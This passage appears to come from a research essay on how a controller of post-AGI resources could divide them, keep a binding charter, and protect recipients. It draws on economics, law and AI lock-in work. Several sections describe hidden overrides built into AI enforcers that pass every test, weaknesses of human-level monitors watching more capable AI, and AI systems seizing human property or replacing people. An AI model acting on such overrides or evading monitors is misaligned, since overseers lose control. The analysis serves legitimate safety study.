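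*Other-Regarding Preferences in General Equilibrium* (Dufwenberg, Heidhues et al., 2009) shows that this problem is general. A person's preferences are separable if how they rank their own purchases does not depend on what other people have. In competitive markets, people with separable preferences behave exactly as if they were selfish, however much they care about others. A controller looking at prices and trades in the settlers' market would therefore see willing traders and no sign of their objections.

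The first welfare theorem generally fails for such people, but Dufwenberg and colleagues prove that the second still holds if any increase in total resources could be divided in a way that made everyone better off. The standard models of altruism, envy and dislike of inequality they consider all meet this condition. Their counterexample is a "hateful society" of two people, each of whom loses two units whenever the other gains one. Destroying all resources is then efficient, because any division that helps one of them hurts the other, but no market would lead them to do it.

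The second theorem still holds, but it is little help to a controller that wants to divide resources and withdraw. Some set of transfers would lead to each efficient outcome, but the controller would have to find the right set. If it picks a starting division merely because that division looks fair, it is relying on the first theorem, which doesn't hold here.

The result also covers only people who care how well off others are by those others' own standards. The settlers object to what the hedonists do, however happy it makes the hedonists. *Sufficient conditions for a "simple" decentralization with consumption externalities* (del Mercato and Nguyen, 2022) covers a broader class of concerns about what others consume. The theorem holds if every outcome that is efficient by people's full preferences is also efficient when each person counts only their own consumption. The settlers' case does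 not meet this condition. Leaving some distant space empty may be efficient once the settlers' objections count, but hedonists would gladly buy that space, and individual settlers would gladly sell it.

Some people care about what others are able to do, even if they never do it. For example, a childless person might want every family to be able to afford childcare, whether or not they use it. Such preferences can also favour taking options away. Dufwenberg and colleagues describe an economy in which one person wants others to have fewer choices and everyone else is selfish. Forcing people to buy exactly what they would have bought anyway would count as an improvement, because it pleases that one person and the others lose nothing they care about.

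A controller could refuse to count preferences about other people's lives. *Individual Sovereignty and Other-Regarding Preferences* (2026) analyses a liberal standard under which each person's preferences about their own outcomes matter and their preferences about others only help to set the weights. It contrasts this with standards that follow people's full preferences whenever everyone agrees, and that can therefore largely ignore what individuals want for themselves. The liberal standard would protect the hedonist from the settler, but it would be a strange choice for dividing distant galaxies. Forethought notes that people will never visit most of the places they make decisions about, so most of the benefit to them will be moral or ideological. A controller that ignored moral and ideological preferences would lose most of the gains it was trying to recover.

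Pelc suggests that a benevolent dictator would first bring people's moral beliefs as close together as possible, and only then arrange trades over the remaining differences. Changing people's values until they agree would reduce the number of objections, but it might also make everyone content with an outcome that many of them would earlier have called a disaster. A vegetarian, for example, wants others to become vegetarians, not for everyone to agree on eating meat.

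### Bargaining over objections

In 1960 the economist Ronald Coase argued that people can settle such conflicts themselves if their rights are clear and bargaining costs nothing. In the example with one settler and one hedonist, suppose the hedonist could build a version of their project that they consider 90 percent as good and that the settler does not mind. The settler could then give the hedonist all their distant space in return for nearby space and the hedonist's promise to build only that version. The settler would get everything they wanted, and the hedonist would get about 89 percent, compared with at most 74.5 percent under the smaller trade.

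The hedonist and the settler could strike this deal whoever held the right to decide what happens in distant space, but who pays depends on who holds that right. The settler must pay for changes if the hedonist may build anything, and the hedonist must pay for permission if the settler has a veto. A controller that divides up galaxies therefore also needs to specify which of these rights comes with them. Dworkin similarly concluded that bidders in his auction need to know what they may do with land before they can decide what it is worth.

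With 1,000 settlers, each would prefer the other 999 to pay for the change. One remedy Hammond describes is to charge whoever causes the effect. If each settler would give up one token to keep a galaxy empty, a hedonist who wants to fill it pays 1,000 tokens. In theory, such charges let markets reach efficient outcomes again. But someone has to set and collect them, and settlers who expect compensation have reason to exaggerate their distress. Hammond adds that such harms tend to violate the condition about mixtures. Someone who loves untouched galaxies may lose most of what they care about when the first colony arrives and very little when the hundredth does, so they might prefer one untouched galaxy and one full one to two that are half full.

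### Would people make these deals?

Some evidence suggests that many people would accept moral trades. In 2024 Pelc asked 2,244 Americans to imagine that they had $100 for a political cause and that a stranger had $100 for the opposite one, and then asked whether they would agree that both should give the money to a charity they liked instead, such as a children's hospital. About 86 percent agreed when the causes were Democratic and Republican, and 73 percent when they were for and against abortion rights. Pelc then tried to make the offer less attractive by proposing a similar deal to 2,139 Democrats and Republicans in the last days before the presidential election, with the money going to public parks. Of these, 83 percent still agreed, as did 78 percent of the strong partisans among them.

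In theory, people should be more willing to trade with a strongly committed opponent, because they would be more pleased to stop that person's donation. In the second survey, the opponent's commitment made no difference, perhaps because people also dislike dealing with committed opponents. In the first, people who had just read about vote-trading in Congress were less willing to trade. The most common specific worry was that the other person would break the deal, and more than a quarter of respondents chose it for the partisan version. Fewer thought it wrong to make deals over moral beliefs, or felt that they would be betraying their own.

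These answers are encouraging but weak evidence, because the trades were imaginary and no money moved. During the 2012 election, a law professor planned a real platform for such swaps, called RePledge, and obtained a favourable opinion from the Federal Election Commission, but the platform never ran because it lacked funds. It is also unclear whether trading makes opponents like each other more. Pelc's draft reported a positive effect too small to be statistically significant. In the abstract of a retitled version, *Moral Trade Under Polarization*, Pelc suggests more hopefully that trade may foster political tolerance.

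Organisations and governments do trade in practice. In 1987 the charity Conservation International bought $650,000 of Bolivia's debt at a discount, and in return Bolivia agreed to protect areas of the Amazon. More than 140 similar swaps have followed. Each involved only a few parties, so none depended on thousands of others joining in.

### Why people would not pay for what they all want

Consensus goods do need thousands, and sometimes billions, of people to join in. As with Christiano's nobles, leaving people free to give is not enough. Dufwenberg and colleagues describe two donors with one unit each and a third person with nothing. Each donor values a unit in the other donor's hands at 1 and a unit in the poor person's hands at two-thirds, so neither gives the poor person anything and each scores 1. If both gave the poor person everything, each would score four-thirds, because each would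 value the other's gift as well as their own. They need a binding agreement to reach that outcome.

When there are many donors, each would rather let the others sign the agreement. An assurance contract, in which people promise to pay only if enough others do too, is meant to prevent this. If the contract requires everyone to sign, nobody can free-ride, but one mistake or one stubborn person can ruin it. If each of 1,000 people would sign with 99.9 percent probability, the contract would succeed only about 37 percent of the time. With a million people, it would practically never succeed.

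A lower threshold lets the contract succeed despite some refusals, but it also tempts people to refuse. Forethought models 1,000 people who value a dollar spent on the consensus good 1 percent as much as a dollar spent on themselves. If at least 900 sign, each signatory pays $1, and everyone gets a benefit they value at $9. But a signature makes a difference only if exactly 899 others sign. In the equilibrium where everyone is equally likely to sign, each person signs with a probability of about 89.5 percent, and the contract succeeds only a third of the time.

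Adding more people increases the gains, but the contract may still fail. Forethought also considers a case with 100 million people. If they value the consensus good at 0.1 percent of private spending, the contract goes through with 99 percent probability. If they value it at 0.001 percent, the probability falls to 0.001 percent, even though each signatory would pay $1 for a benefit worth $900.

Other versions have similar weaknesses. A dominant assurance contract pays signatories a small bonus if too few people sign, but people may still hold out in the hope that enough others will sign without them. Quadratic funding matches private donations, but it needs a source of matching money. A controller could hold back some resources for this before dividing the rest, though that would effectively be a tax. Forethought also cites a proof that, among certain single-round mechanisms, no voluntary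 scheme can guarantee that everyone will contribute. It has looked less closely at schemes with several rounds, where people can see who contributed earlier, so a better method may exist.

With very advanced technology, someone who expects a deal might avoid contributing by altering their own mind so that they no longer value the good. The organiser would then leave them out, knowing they would refuse, and the others would provide what the person used to want. If everyone did this, nobody would want a deal any more, and none would be made.

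The organiser could respond by announcing that the deal depends on everyone who has ever valued the good. Changing your mind would then destroy the deal and let down your former self. But this works only if the announcement comes before people alter themselves, so Forethought expects a race to commit first. A controller has an advantage because it could announce the rule before giving anyone a share. It would still need to verify what people used to value, and to be in charge when contributions were due.

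Forethought prefers taxation because of these problems. A tax doesn't depend on each person's consent, so nobody gains by refusing to sign or ceasing to care about the good. But it takes money from people who never valued the good.

### Threats and bans

Free exchange also lets people profit by making threats. In Forethought's example, Alice does not care about animals, but she threatens to mistreat a great many of them unless Bob, who does care, gives her resources. Whether or not Bob gives in, he may think the world would have been better without Alice. Coordination can make threats more effective, because a group that pools its resources can be threatened with something all its members hate. People with the correct moral view may be less willing to make threats, so they could lose most of their resources to extortion even if nobody carries out a threat.

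A judge enforcing a ban on threats would have to tell them apart from ordinary bargains. Accepting the settler's money to leave a galaxy empty is a fair trade if the hedonist always intended to fill it with bliss, but extortion if the hedonist invented the plan in order to be paid. The building plans could be identical in both cases, so the judge would have to know what the hedonist would have done if the settler had not cared. Ord's counterfactual trust requires the same knowledge. Forethought also doubts whether people with different values would agree on a legal system that reliably prevented threats, or whether it would last.

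The opposite danger is that people vote to forbid what they dislike. If settlers outnumber hedonists, they could ban artificial bliss everywhere, leaving the hedonists with 99 percent of the resources but almost no use for them. A majority that merely found bliss pointless might do this even if it gained very little. Hedonists could try to pay the settlers to lift the ban, but they would be paying to use resources they already owned.

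### The powers a controller would have to keep

A controller therefore cannot divide the resources and withdraw. It, or some body it creates, would have to protect shares from seizure, enforce contracts, collect taxes for consensus goods, forbid threats, and decide which objections may limit what people do with their shares. Whoever holds these powers could also use any of them to make the shares worthless to their owners.

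Even protecting shares and enforcing contracts would require powers that could be abused. The settler's deal with the hedonist depends on what the hedonist builds in distant galaxies over millions of years, so an enforcer would need to inspect those galaxies and be able to stop the work. It could then invent breaches by its critics or refuse to enforce contracts made with them. A rule that took back unused shares would bring idle galaxies into use, but would hurt people who wanted theirs left empty.

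In Forethought's spending model, a tax that achieved the coordinated even split would take 99 percent of what people own. People would be very pleased if it funded something they all valued. But if the controller decided what that was, it could recover nearly everything it had given away by declaring that everyone wants its own favourite project. It could let people vote on how to spend the money, but a majority might then tax everyone else to fund its own religion. Requiring 90 percent support would make this harder, but it would also let any group of more than 10 percent demand favours for its votes.

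A ban on threats could become a ban on hard bargaining. A settler who refuses to sell until the hedonist changes the project is using their only leverage, and a hostile judge could call it extortion. If the ban covered only threats to do something the person making the threat would not otherwise want to do, it would allow such refusals. But it would also miss people who had trained themselves to want what others feared.

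The hardest rules to write would be the limits on how people may use their shares. Without limits, one owner could fill a galaxy with torture, but a controller with a general power to forbid offensive uses could ban bliss, just as a hostile majority might. A short list of forbidden acts, fixed before the auction, would at least let people know what they could do with the resources they bid on. Somebody would need the power to amend the list to cover acts that nobody had thought of yet. The controller could give that power to judges or to an assembly chosen by the recipients, but this would matter only if the controller obeyed their decisions.

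## Whether a controller can bind itself

A controller could promise to obey such judges, but nobody could make it keep the promise. A charter here is the controller's standing commitment to a division of resources and to rules for using them. Revocation means taking back a share, such as a galaxy, or making it useless to its owner, for instance through heavy taxes.

### When a good promise becomes a bad one

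People can make a promise sincerely, keep the same goals, and still find later that they would do better to break it. Economists call this time inconsistency. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott 1977) illustrates it with patents. A government that wants new inventions promises inventors a temporary monopoly. Once an invention exists, the best policy is to let everyone copy it, because the inventor has already done the work. Inventors who expect this invent less. The problem arises even if the government is far-sighted and clear about its aims, because people act on what they expect it to do later, and once they have acted, it has no reason to consider how its policy influenced them.

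A controller with AI labour would not need people's work, but it might want their honest criticism, or values that nobody has thought of yet. Suppose it values a century of such exploration at 10, and would give up 4 by letting people hold the shares that make them willing to explore. At the outset, the promise is worth 6 to the controller. After the century, it has the ideas and would gain another 4 by taking the shares back. Recipients who foresee this will say only what the controller likes to hear, so the exploration never happens.

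Kydland and Prescott show that the problem disappears if people's earlier decisions don't depend on later policy, or if the policymaker doesn't care about those decisions. A controller that wants people to be well off, and wants nothing from them in return, might be in this position. It could give shares away even if no one believed they would last.

Kindness can also undermine a charter's rules. In another of Kydland and Prescott's examples, people build houses on a flood plain because they know the government will put up dams and levees once the houses are there. Recipients might similarly gamble with their galaxies if they expected a kind controller to replace any they lost, and the replacements would have to come from somebody else's share.

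### The condition for keeping a charter

Let *K* be how good the controller expects the outcome to be, by its own values at the time, if it keeps the charter. Let *R* be the same for revoking it, after subtracting any cost of doing so. The charter lasts until date *T* only if

Kₜ ≥ Rₜ at every date *t* up to *T*

Revoking the charter gives the controller resources to spend as it likes. Three things could outweigh that gain: its concern for the recipients, its dislike of breaking its word, and any penalty other people could impose on it. Other people can impose almost no penalty on a controller, so only the first two remain, and both are forms of goodwill. With or without a charter, the controller will leave the shares alone only as long as its goodwill is strong enough, and if that goodwill ever fails, it will revoke any charter it has made. Making a promise might strengthen the goodwill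 of a controller that hates to break one, but the controller would also be the judge of whether it had broken the promise.

Small annual risks add up over the periods at stake. If the inequality has a 99.9 percent chance of holding in any given year, and the years are independent, the charter has about a 90 percent chance of lasting a century and less than a 1 percent chance of lasting 5,000 years. A controller with a steady character would do better, but a single lapse could still end the charter, because the controller may have spent the resources by the time it regrets taking them.

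### Why the two sides cannot simply make a deal

The Coase theorem implied that the settler and the hedonist could reach an efficient outcome by bargaining, whoever held the rights. Acemoglu (2003), in *Why not a political Coase theorem?*, asks why the same reasoning so often fails in politics. If a ruler's policies make a country poorer than it needs to be, the ruler and the citizens could agree on better policies and split the gain.

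He answers that the state enforces most contracts, so nobody can enforce a contract against the people who control the state. Those people cannot commit to leaving their power unused while they hold it. They could give it up in return for payments, but citizens cannot commit to keep paying someone who can no longer make them pay. A controller has the same two problems. Recipients have no reason to believe that their shares are safe while it keeps its power, and if it gives up its power, it has to trust them to compensate it.

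Ordinary rulers can earn some trust by dealing with the same citizens year after year, because citizens can punish a broken promise. As an invented example, suppose a ruler promises to take only 20 a year in tax, and values each year's revenue at nine-tenths of the previous year's. Keeping the promise is worth 200 to the ruler. If this year's output is 100, seizing all of it and never collecting anything again is worth only 100, so the ruler keeps the promise. But if the citizens invest heavily and output reaches 250, the ruler will seize it. In Acemoglu's model, taxes that discourage investment may therefore be necessary to keep output low enough that the ruler isn't tempted to take everything.

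A controller would have less to fear from such punishment. If its machines could still produce 100 a year after it seized the shares, seizing them would be worth 1,000 even if the citizens refused to work. Shares could also become more tempting to seize over time, as their owners turned empty galaxies into valuable ones.

In *The Political Coase Theorem*, a laboratory experiment, groups did better when players had more ways to commit themselves, even if some players had more of these than others, and even if using them required a shift in political power. This supports the view that commitment matters, though a laboratory game is very different from a controller's situation.

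### Two kinds of unlimited power

In *The Concept of Law* (1961), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart considered the similar question of whether a parliament with unlimited legal power can limit itself. He compared two ideas of an all-powerful God. A God with "continuing" omnipotence has the same unlimited power at every moment, and so can never reduce it. A God with "self-embracing" omnipotence can do anything once, including permanently giving up some of that power. Hart thought that the British Parliament had the continuing kind, so any parliament could repeal the laws of an earlier one. He regarded this as a fact about the rules that courts and officials accept, and those rules might have been different.

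A controller with continuing power cannot bind itself with a charter, because the charter is only its latest order, which it can replace at any time. To bind itself, it would need self-embracing power and would have to use it, after which it would no longer control the shares.

Whatever the charter says, the kind of power a controller has depends on whether those who carry out its orders would refuse an order to take the shares back, much as a parliament's depends on what judges would do with a later law. A controller could bribe, frighten or replace human soldiers and officials, so it would probably struggle to ensure that they would refuse forever.

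### Handing the charter to AI systems

AI might provide an enforcer that a controller could not bribe or frighten. MacAskill's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025) describes how a dominant power could make a constitution last indefinitely. The power would build an artificial general intelligence (AGI) whose goal was to enforce the constitution. An AGI is an AI that can do any task at least as well as a human. The power would then let the AGI run the country, or make all military and police AIs and robots loyal to the constitution. Copies stored in many places would protect the AGI from accidents, and the original could be reloaded to check that the working systems stayed loyal as they learned and changed. MacAskill compares this to summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution.

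If the constitution were a charter, a controller that later wanted Ada's galaxy back would have to give the order to machines built to refuse it. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) argues that AI institutions of this kind could pursue a wide variety of goals for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. However, its main case is an institution that protects its goals from outsiders and from gradual change. A controller that binds itself has to protect the charter from itself, and because it built the machines that enforce the charter, it had the best opportunity to leave a way out.

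The AI systems would first have to keep their goals. Storing a goal without errors is fairly easy, since computers can detect and repair damaged data. But systems acting in the world have to learn, and learning might change what they want or how they interpret a word like "consent". Finnveden and colleagues suggest resetting the systems often and having versions that have learned less supervise those that have learned more. For important decisions, the institution could give several fresh copies the same evidence in different orders and let them vote. If nine copies each had an independent 1 percent chance of misjudging a case, a majority would be wrong about once in 80 million cases. Voting would not help, however, if the same argument misled all of them.

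Finnveden and colleagues think it more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate drift from within, though they are less sure of this than of its ability to store its goals or defeat challengers. Preventing drift would be easier for a dominant institution because it could ban any rival AI that cut corners. Its own systems could then be only about as capable as humans, and checking them could be slow and expensive.

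A second requirement is that the controller has no hidden override, and testing may not find one. *AGI and Lock-in* points out that an AI could behave well in every test and badly only when it sees something the testers cannot produce, such as the factors of an extremely large number. A controller could deliberately create such an override by multiplying two huge prime numbers, building the product into the system, and keeping the primes as a password. Inspectors would then have to find the override by reading the system's internal workings, with much better tools than existed when the paper appeared.

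The methods that prevent drift could also serve as an override. Anyone who can reset the AI systems or replace the stored original can change what the systems enforce. The controller would therefore have to give up this access too, and leave the systems to maintain and repair one another. But then nobody could correct them if they had misunderstood the charter from the start.

The controller must also be unable to build something stronger than the enforcer. Watching the controller itself would be cheap. According to Finnveden and colleagues, hardware with probably at least as much computing power as a human brain rented for about $10 an hour in 2022, so using it to watch one person around the clock would have cost less than $90,000 a year. Watching the controller's AI systems would be harder, because a human-level monitor may not understand what a more capable system is doing. The enforcer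 would probably have to restrict the controller's AI research, keep it from building weapons, and stop it from sending unauthorised spacecraft to places where it could start again. Nobody could then overrule the enforcer, so it would be the new controller, though with goals that the old one had chosen.

Finally, outsiders may need to verify all this. MacAskill thinks two countries could in principle have AGI enforce a treaty between them, if each could verify that the other's military and police AIs were loyal to the treaty. Each country would presumably have its own experts and intelligence services, but recipients of shares might have only the inspectors and instruments that the controller allowed them. Even a perfect inspection of the enforcer would not reveal a second robot army hidden near another star.

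How much verification matters depends on why the controller wants to be bound. If it only wants to protect people from its own future decisions, the charter can work even if nobody trusts it. But if it wants people to criticise it freely, or to help it while it is still competing for power, they have to trust the charter.

A controller might also bind itself by changing its own preferences. Forethought expects that people will eventually be able to choose their preferences precisely, including a preference to keep the ones they have chosen. A controller could give itself a permanent preference for respecting the shares, which would make *K* greater than *R* at every date without a separate enforcer. For an AI controller, this would be much like aligning an enforcer, and inspectors could look for the change in its code. A human controller might find it much harder to prove that it had made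 the change.

### Why a controller would agree to it

A controller has the best reason to bind itself before it has won. Suppose a contender has a 50 percent chance of winning alone and an 80 percent chance with allies, and that it values resources linearly, with all of them worth 1. If it promises the allies a quarter and they believe it, its expected value is 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6, compared with 0.5 if it competes alone. It would gain from promising any share below 37.5 percent. If value instead grew with the square root of resources, it would gain from promising up to about 61 percent. But after winning, it would do better to keep the allies' share, so they will help only if it has already bound itself.

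Binding could also prevent a fight. Suppose a weaker rival has a 30 percent chance of winning a war today but expects to have only a 5 percent chance next year, and war would destroy a fifth of the resources. If the rival values resources linearly, fighting now is worth as much to it as a guaranteed 24 percent of the original resources. A promise of 25 percent would be better for both sides, but the stronger side would have little reason to keep it next year, so the rival fights. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that groups with different values could jointly design AI systems that embody a compromise, then give those systems the military power to enforce it.

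This would be most practical while several groups still had enough power to inspect the work. However, they might not yet have AI that they could trust with the job, and once one group had won, it would have much less reason to finish. Finnveden and colleagues note that an institution could become stable gradually, with early investments securing it for a few decades and later ones for centuries. Forethought calls this "lock-in escape velocity" and describes leaders who use ten years in power to secure the next twenty, and those twenty to secure another forty. The process works less well for a charter, because leaders want to extend their own power, whereas a controller would have to keep renewing limits that it might prefer to let lapse. The first agreement would therefore have to leave the renewals to someone else.

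In *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages*, Herd thinks a secure controller is unlikely to commit itself to a future path or ethics, because doing so means "giving up freedom". Finnveden and colleagues similarly allow that perhaps almost nobody would build an extremely stable institution whose goal they could not later change themselves. Keeping that freedom might let a controller grow wiser, as Herd hopes, but it also leaves everyone else's shares dependent on the controller's later decisions.

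Some rulers have wanted to make their decisions permanent. The pharaoh Akhenaten suppressed the worship of gods other than Aten and gave his monuments names declaring that they would last forever, though people demolished many of them after his death. But Akhenaten was trying to bind other people. MacAskill's argument that rulers will want lasting control is also about controlling others. He points out that keeping power helps people protect whatever they value, and that leaving the future open to fascists, for example, might seem reckless. This gives a controller a reason to entrench its own position, but it supports a charter only if the controller sees its own later decisions as one of the dangers.

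A controller that worried about its later decisions might well give up some freedom, much as people put savings where they can't easily spend them. But such a controller would probably also be more humble than most and less likely to revoke the shares anyway. Binding after victory may therefore appeal mainly to the controllers that need it least. Before victory, even a very selfish contender might accept binding if it needed allies.

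### Making mistakes permanent

Binding also preserves any errors in the charter. If its drafters wrongly assumed that digital minds could not have interests, the enforcer would keep denying them shares even after the controller and most of the recipients had recognised the mistake.

Whether binding is worth this risk depends on how likely each failure is. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the charter contains a mistake that halves its value to the recipients, and that an unbound controller would always correct the mistake but has a 30 percent chance of revoking everything. The recipients can expect 95 percent of the possible value if the controller is bound and 70 percent if it is not. If the chance of a mistake is instead 60 percent and the chance of revocation 10 percent, they can expect 70 percent with binding and 90 percent without it. The controller would weigh these risks differently,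 because it would revoke the charter only when its own values at the time favoured doing so.

Protecting the enforcer from drift could make mistakes even harder to find. *AGI and Lock-in* notes that an institution afraid enough of changing its values could keep its AI systems away from troublesome arguments, or stop philosophical progress throughout society. A charter that lasted this way would preserve people's shares but prevent much of the moral discovery that made having many holders worthwhile.

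The paper's preferred kind of stability would resist all change except from a few approved sources, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. If the controller could approve amendments alone, it could revoke the charter by amending it. If the recipients had to agree, they might block corrections that would take something from them, such as a transfer of galaxies to digital minds. A shorter charter would preserve fewer mistakes, but it would leave the controller more ways to make the shares worthless.

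## Whether recipients need power of their own

A charter would be safer if recipients could punish the controller for breaking it. Ordinary governments pose a similar problem, which scholars call Weingast's dilemma after the political scientist Barry Weingast. Owners need a government strong enough to protect their property, but a government that strong can also take it. In *The Economic Role of Political Institutions*, Weingast (1992) argues that thriving markets need firm limits on the state's ability to confiscate wealth. He credits federalism with providing these limits in eighteenth-century England and in the United States.

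### Resisting together

Weingast (1997) argues in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* that citizens must coordinate to enforce such limits. Suppose a ruler governs farmers and townspeople, who own 10 units each, and the ruler has to back down only if both groups resist. Each group that resists loses 1 unit. If the ruler takes 4 from the farmers and both groups resist, the farmers get their property back and each group ends up with 9. But if the townspeople don't resist, they keep all 10, and the farmers can't stop the ruler alone. The ruler can therefore take from one group at a time, and can make this safer by giving the other group part of what was taken.

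The townspeople have a reason to help if they expect to need help themselves. They lose 1 by resisting now, but they lose 4 if they abandon the farmers and the farmers later abandon them. Both groups also have to agree on what calls for resistance. A constitution can settle this with a clear rule, such as a ban on taking land without paying for it. Once each group expects the other to resist when the ruler breaks the rule, the ruler does better to follow it.

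Jacobi, Mittal and Weingast (2015), in *Creating a Self-Stabilizing Constitution*, use this idea to explain why the US Constitution has survived for more than two centuries when most national constitutions last less than two decades. They argue that a lasting constitution must give citizens clear points to rally around and lower the stakes of politics, so that nobody has too much to lose by obeying it. A charter could draw a clear line against seizing a galaxy more easily than against excessive taxes, so a controller that feared resistance would probably use taxes.

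People also need to know when the ruler has overstepped. In the model in *Self-Enforcing Democracy* (Fearon 2006), each citizen sees only a private sign of how the government is behaving, such as their own standard of living. If these signs are unreliable, the threat of rebellion deters rulers from stealing only if citizens sometimes rebel against a ruler who has done nothing wrong. Owners of distant galaxies would have very poor information about one another. If one of them fell silent, the rest might learn of it millions of years later and still not know whether the ruler had seized that owner's galaxy or there had been an accident.

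A trusted court could help by announcing publicly what counts as a breach. Hadfield and Weingast (2014), in *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law*, argue that if an institution tells ordinary people clearly and openly what to punish, they can enforce law without a central power by refusing to cooperate with offenders or by damaging their reputations. This would work against a controller only if the controller needed people's cooperation or cared about its reputation. Coordination combines whatever power people have, which may be close to none if machines do all the work and all the fighting.

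### Why rulers accepted merchant guilds

Medieval merchants restrained rulers they could not have defeated. A merchant who took goods to a foreign port had nobody to appeal to if the ruler seized them or let local people steal them. Hadfield and Weingast cite a 1994 study that Weingast wrote with the economists Avner Greif and Paul Milgrom on how merchants still obtained protection. Rulers taxed trade and wanted more of it, so they had good reason to promise every visitor safety, but no single merchant could rely on the promise.

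Suppose a ruler collects 10 a year from each of 100 merchants, and values each year's revenue at four-fifths of the previous year's. One merchant arrives with a cargo worth 60. His future visits are worth 40 to the ruler, so if he alone would stay away afterwards, the ruler gains by robbing him. If another merchant would take his place, the ruler loses no future revenue. But if all 100 merchants would stay away, the ruler loses future revenue worth 4,000.

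A voluntary boycott tends to collapse, however. Once the port is nearly empty, foreign goods sell there at high prices, and the ruler has good reason to protect the few merchants who still come. Each merchant can therefore trust a private offer of safety and is tempted to accept it. A guild solved this problem because it could punish members, for instance by expelling anyone who traded during an embargo. The Hanse, a league of German trading towns, placed an embargo on Flanders in 1358 and returned in 1360 with wider privileges.

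Rulers could gain from accepting a guild that could hurt them, because more merchants would come once they felt safe. Myerson's *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State* (2008) makes a similar argument about people competing for power. A contender's supporters, like the allies promised a quarter of all resources, will doubt him if he can later cheat them one by one. He can recruit more of them by forming a court or council that could cause his downfall.

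The guild could withhold trade, and Myerson's court can threaten a leader only while the leader still depends on the court's members. A contender might accept such a court to win, then build a robot army that made the court harmless.

### A ruler that lives off its subjects

The economist Mancur Olson argued in 1993 that even a selfish ruler with no rivals has a reason to limit what he takes. A bandit passing through a village takes everything. If he settles there and expects to stay, he does better to leave the villagers enough to keep working, because he will live off what they produce. Olson called this stake in their output an encompassing interest, and developed the argument with Martin McGuire in 1996.

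Self-interest limits how much a ruler takes, but it doesn't make the ruler generous. Suppose people produce 100 units when untaxed and one unit less for each percentage point of tax. The ruler's revenue peaks at a tax rate of 50 percent, when people produce 50 units and the ruler takes 25. A higher rate would leave both worse off, while a lower rate would benefit the people but reduce the ruler's revenue.

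In *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, Thompson (2025) applies this to a superintelligence that gives no weight to human welfare. The AI's goal is to make paperclips, and it needs zinc, which people own. Thompson considers four situations, and people's position generally weakens from one to the next.

In the first case, governments can still punish the AI, for example with fines or limits on its electricity. The AI buys the zinc rather than stealing it if it expects punishment, but people will punish a theft only if doing so is less bad for them than putting up with it.

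Next, Thompson supposes that no government can punish the AI but that people can move some of their production to the territory of a rival AI. The local AI can take everything now and receive little later, or take less each year and keep people from leaving. Let *S* be what it gets in the year it takes everything, *s* what it gets in each year after that, and *T* what it gets each year if it limits itself. If it values next year's income at a fraction δ of this year's, it limits itself when

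δ(S − s) ≥ S − T

With illustrative values of 100 for *S*, 40 for *T* and 10 for *s*, δ has to be at least two-thirds.

The third situation is the closest to a sole controller's, because people have nowhere to go. The same inequality applies, but here a complete seizure reduces later income because people have less reason to produce zinc. Thompson expects a digital mind without a natural lifespan to be patient, so he predicts it will tax people like a "rational autocrat". It might even limit its own powers to encourage them to produce more. He adds that, for the same reason, it would keep slaves healthy and educated if this raised their output.

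Finally, the AI has only one chance to take anything. People respond by producing just enough to live on, so there is nothing worth stealing, and a fairly patient AI pays in advance for zinc they haven't made yet. In the model, the AI can't take back its payment after the zinc arrives, although a controller could.

### Whether the controller needs what people make

In the last three situations, people are safe because the AI wants something that only they will produce for it, or that they produce more cheaply than it can. Thompson defends this assumption with the principle of comparative advantage. Even if the AI is better than people at making zinc, it may have more valuable uses for its computing power, such as interstellar engineering, and might therefore leave the zinc to them.

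This is a reason to use people's labour if they are there anyway, but people also take up land, energy and materials. Suppose the inhabitants of a planet produce 100 units a year and pay 40 in tax, while machines there would produce 1,000. By leaving the people there, the controller gives up 960 units a year. If replacing them had a one-time cost of 5,000 units, the controller would recover it in a little over five years. A more patient controller therefore has more reason to replace them, whereas in Thompson's model patience protects people.

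Carvalho's *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025) describes a similar possibility as unlikely but catastrophic. He argues that throughout history, owners of capital have depended on workers, and rulers on large populations for production and armies. Capable AI and robots would end this dependence, giving elites reason to undo reforms such as public education and no reason to support a basic income. He thinks it might become more efficient to replace people even in work where they have a comparative advantage.

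The same question matters for proposals to give AIs rights. *AI Rights for Human Safety*, by Goldstein and Salib, argues that if AIs could own property, make contracts and sue, they and humans would gain more from many small trades than from trying to destroy each other. In an online discussion of the paper, one of them said that a key question for long-term trade was whether humans would keep an absolute or comparative advantage in making some goods.

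Thompson also briefly considers an AI that needs nothing from people. He writes that it would have little reason to steal but might harm people as a side effect of its projects, in which case they could pay it to stop. But they would probably have nothing to pay with. A controller that owned all the machines might still want honest criticism, new values or admiration, which people could withhold. It might need only a few thousand people for that, though, and would have no such reason to protect everyone else.

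### Owners who fear being next

Assadi argues in *The case for AI property rights* that the strong can have reason to respect weak owners' property even if those owners produce nothing. All the private and state property in Alaska is worth about $1 trillion, and the other 49 states could amend the Constitution and take it. Assadi thinks they refrain mainly because everyone else would then fear being next and stop working and investing. If AIs owned property, they would have the same reason to leave human property alone, even if humans only lived off their investments.

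Assadi's main evidence is the Bolsheviks' attempt to abolish most private property between 1918 and 1921. In the AXRP podcast interview *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, he says that industrial output fell by about 80 percent and the grain harvest by 40 percent. Russia was also fighting a civil war after years of world war, so the seizures caused only part of this collapse. The case still shows how much harm a government can do by seizing property from the people who grow its food.

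The podcast's host, Daniel Filan, objected that AIs could make property rights depend on usefulness. They might take property from humans, who produced nothing, and reassure every AI that still worked. Assadi answered that newer models would eventually make each AI obsolete, so an AI with savings would not want a rule that the useless lose everything. AIs that never expected to become obsolete might still fear a strike by weaker ones. Filan pointed out that people who worry about how future AIs will treat them still mostly eat pigs, apparently without fearing the precedent. Assadi replied that pigs don't take part in any system of mutual respect for rights, and that most people have never thought about the comparison.

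Filan's worry about chain reactions is harder to answer. He imagined that each AI had a 0.5 percent chance of seizing some human property, and that one seizure would make others more likely. With 200 AIs acting independently, the chance that at least one would seize property is about 63 percent. Assadi agreed that this was somewhat concerning but thought the other AIs might stop the offender to protect the system.

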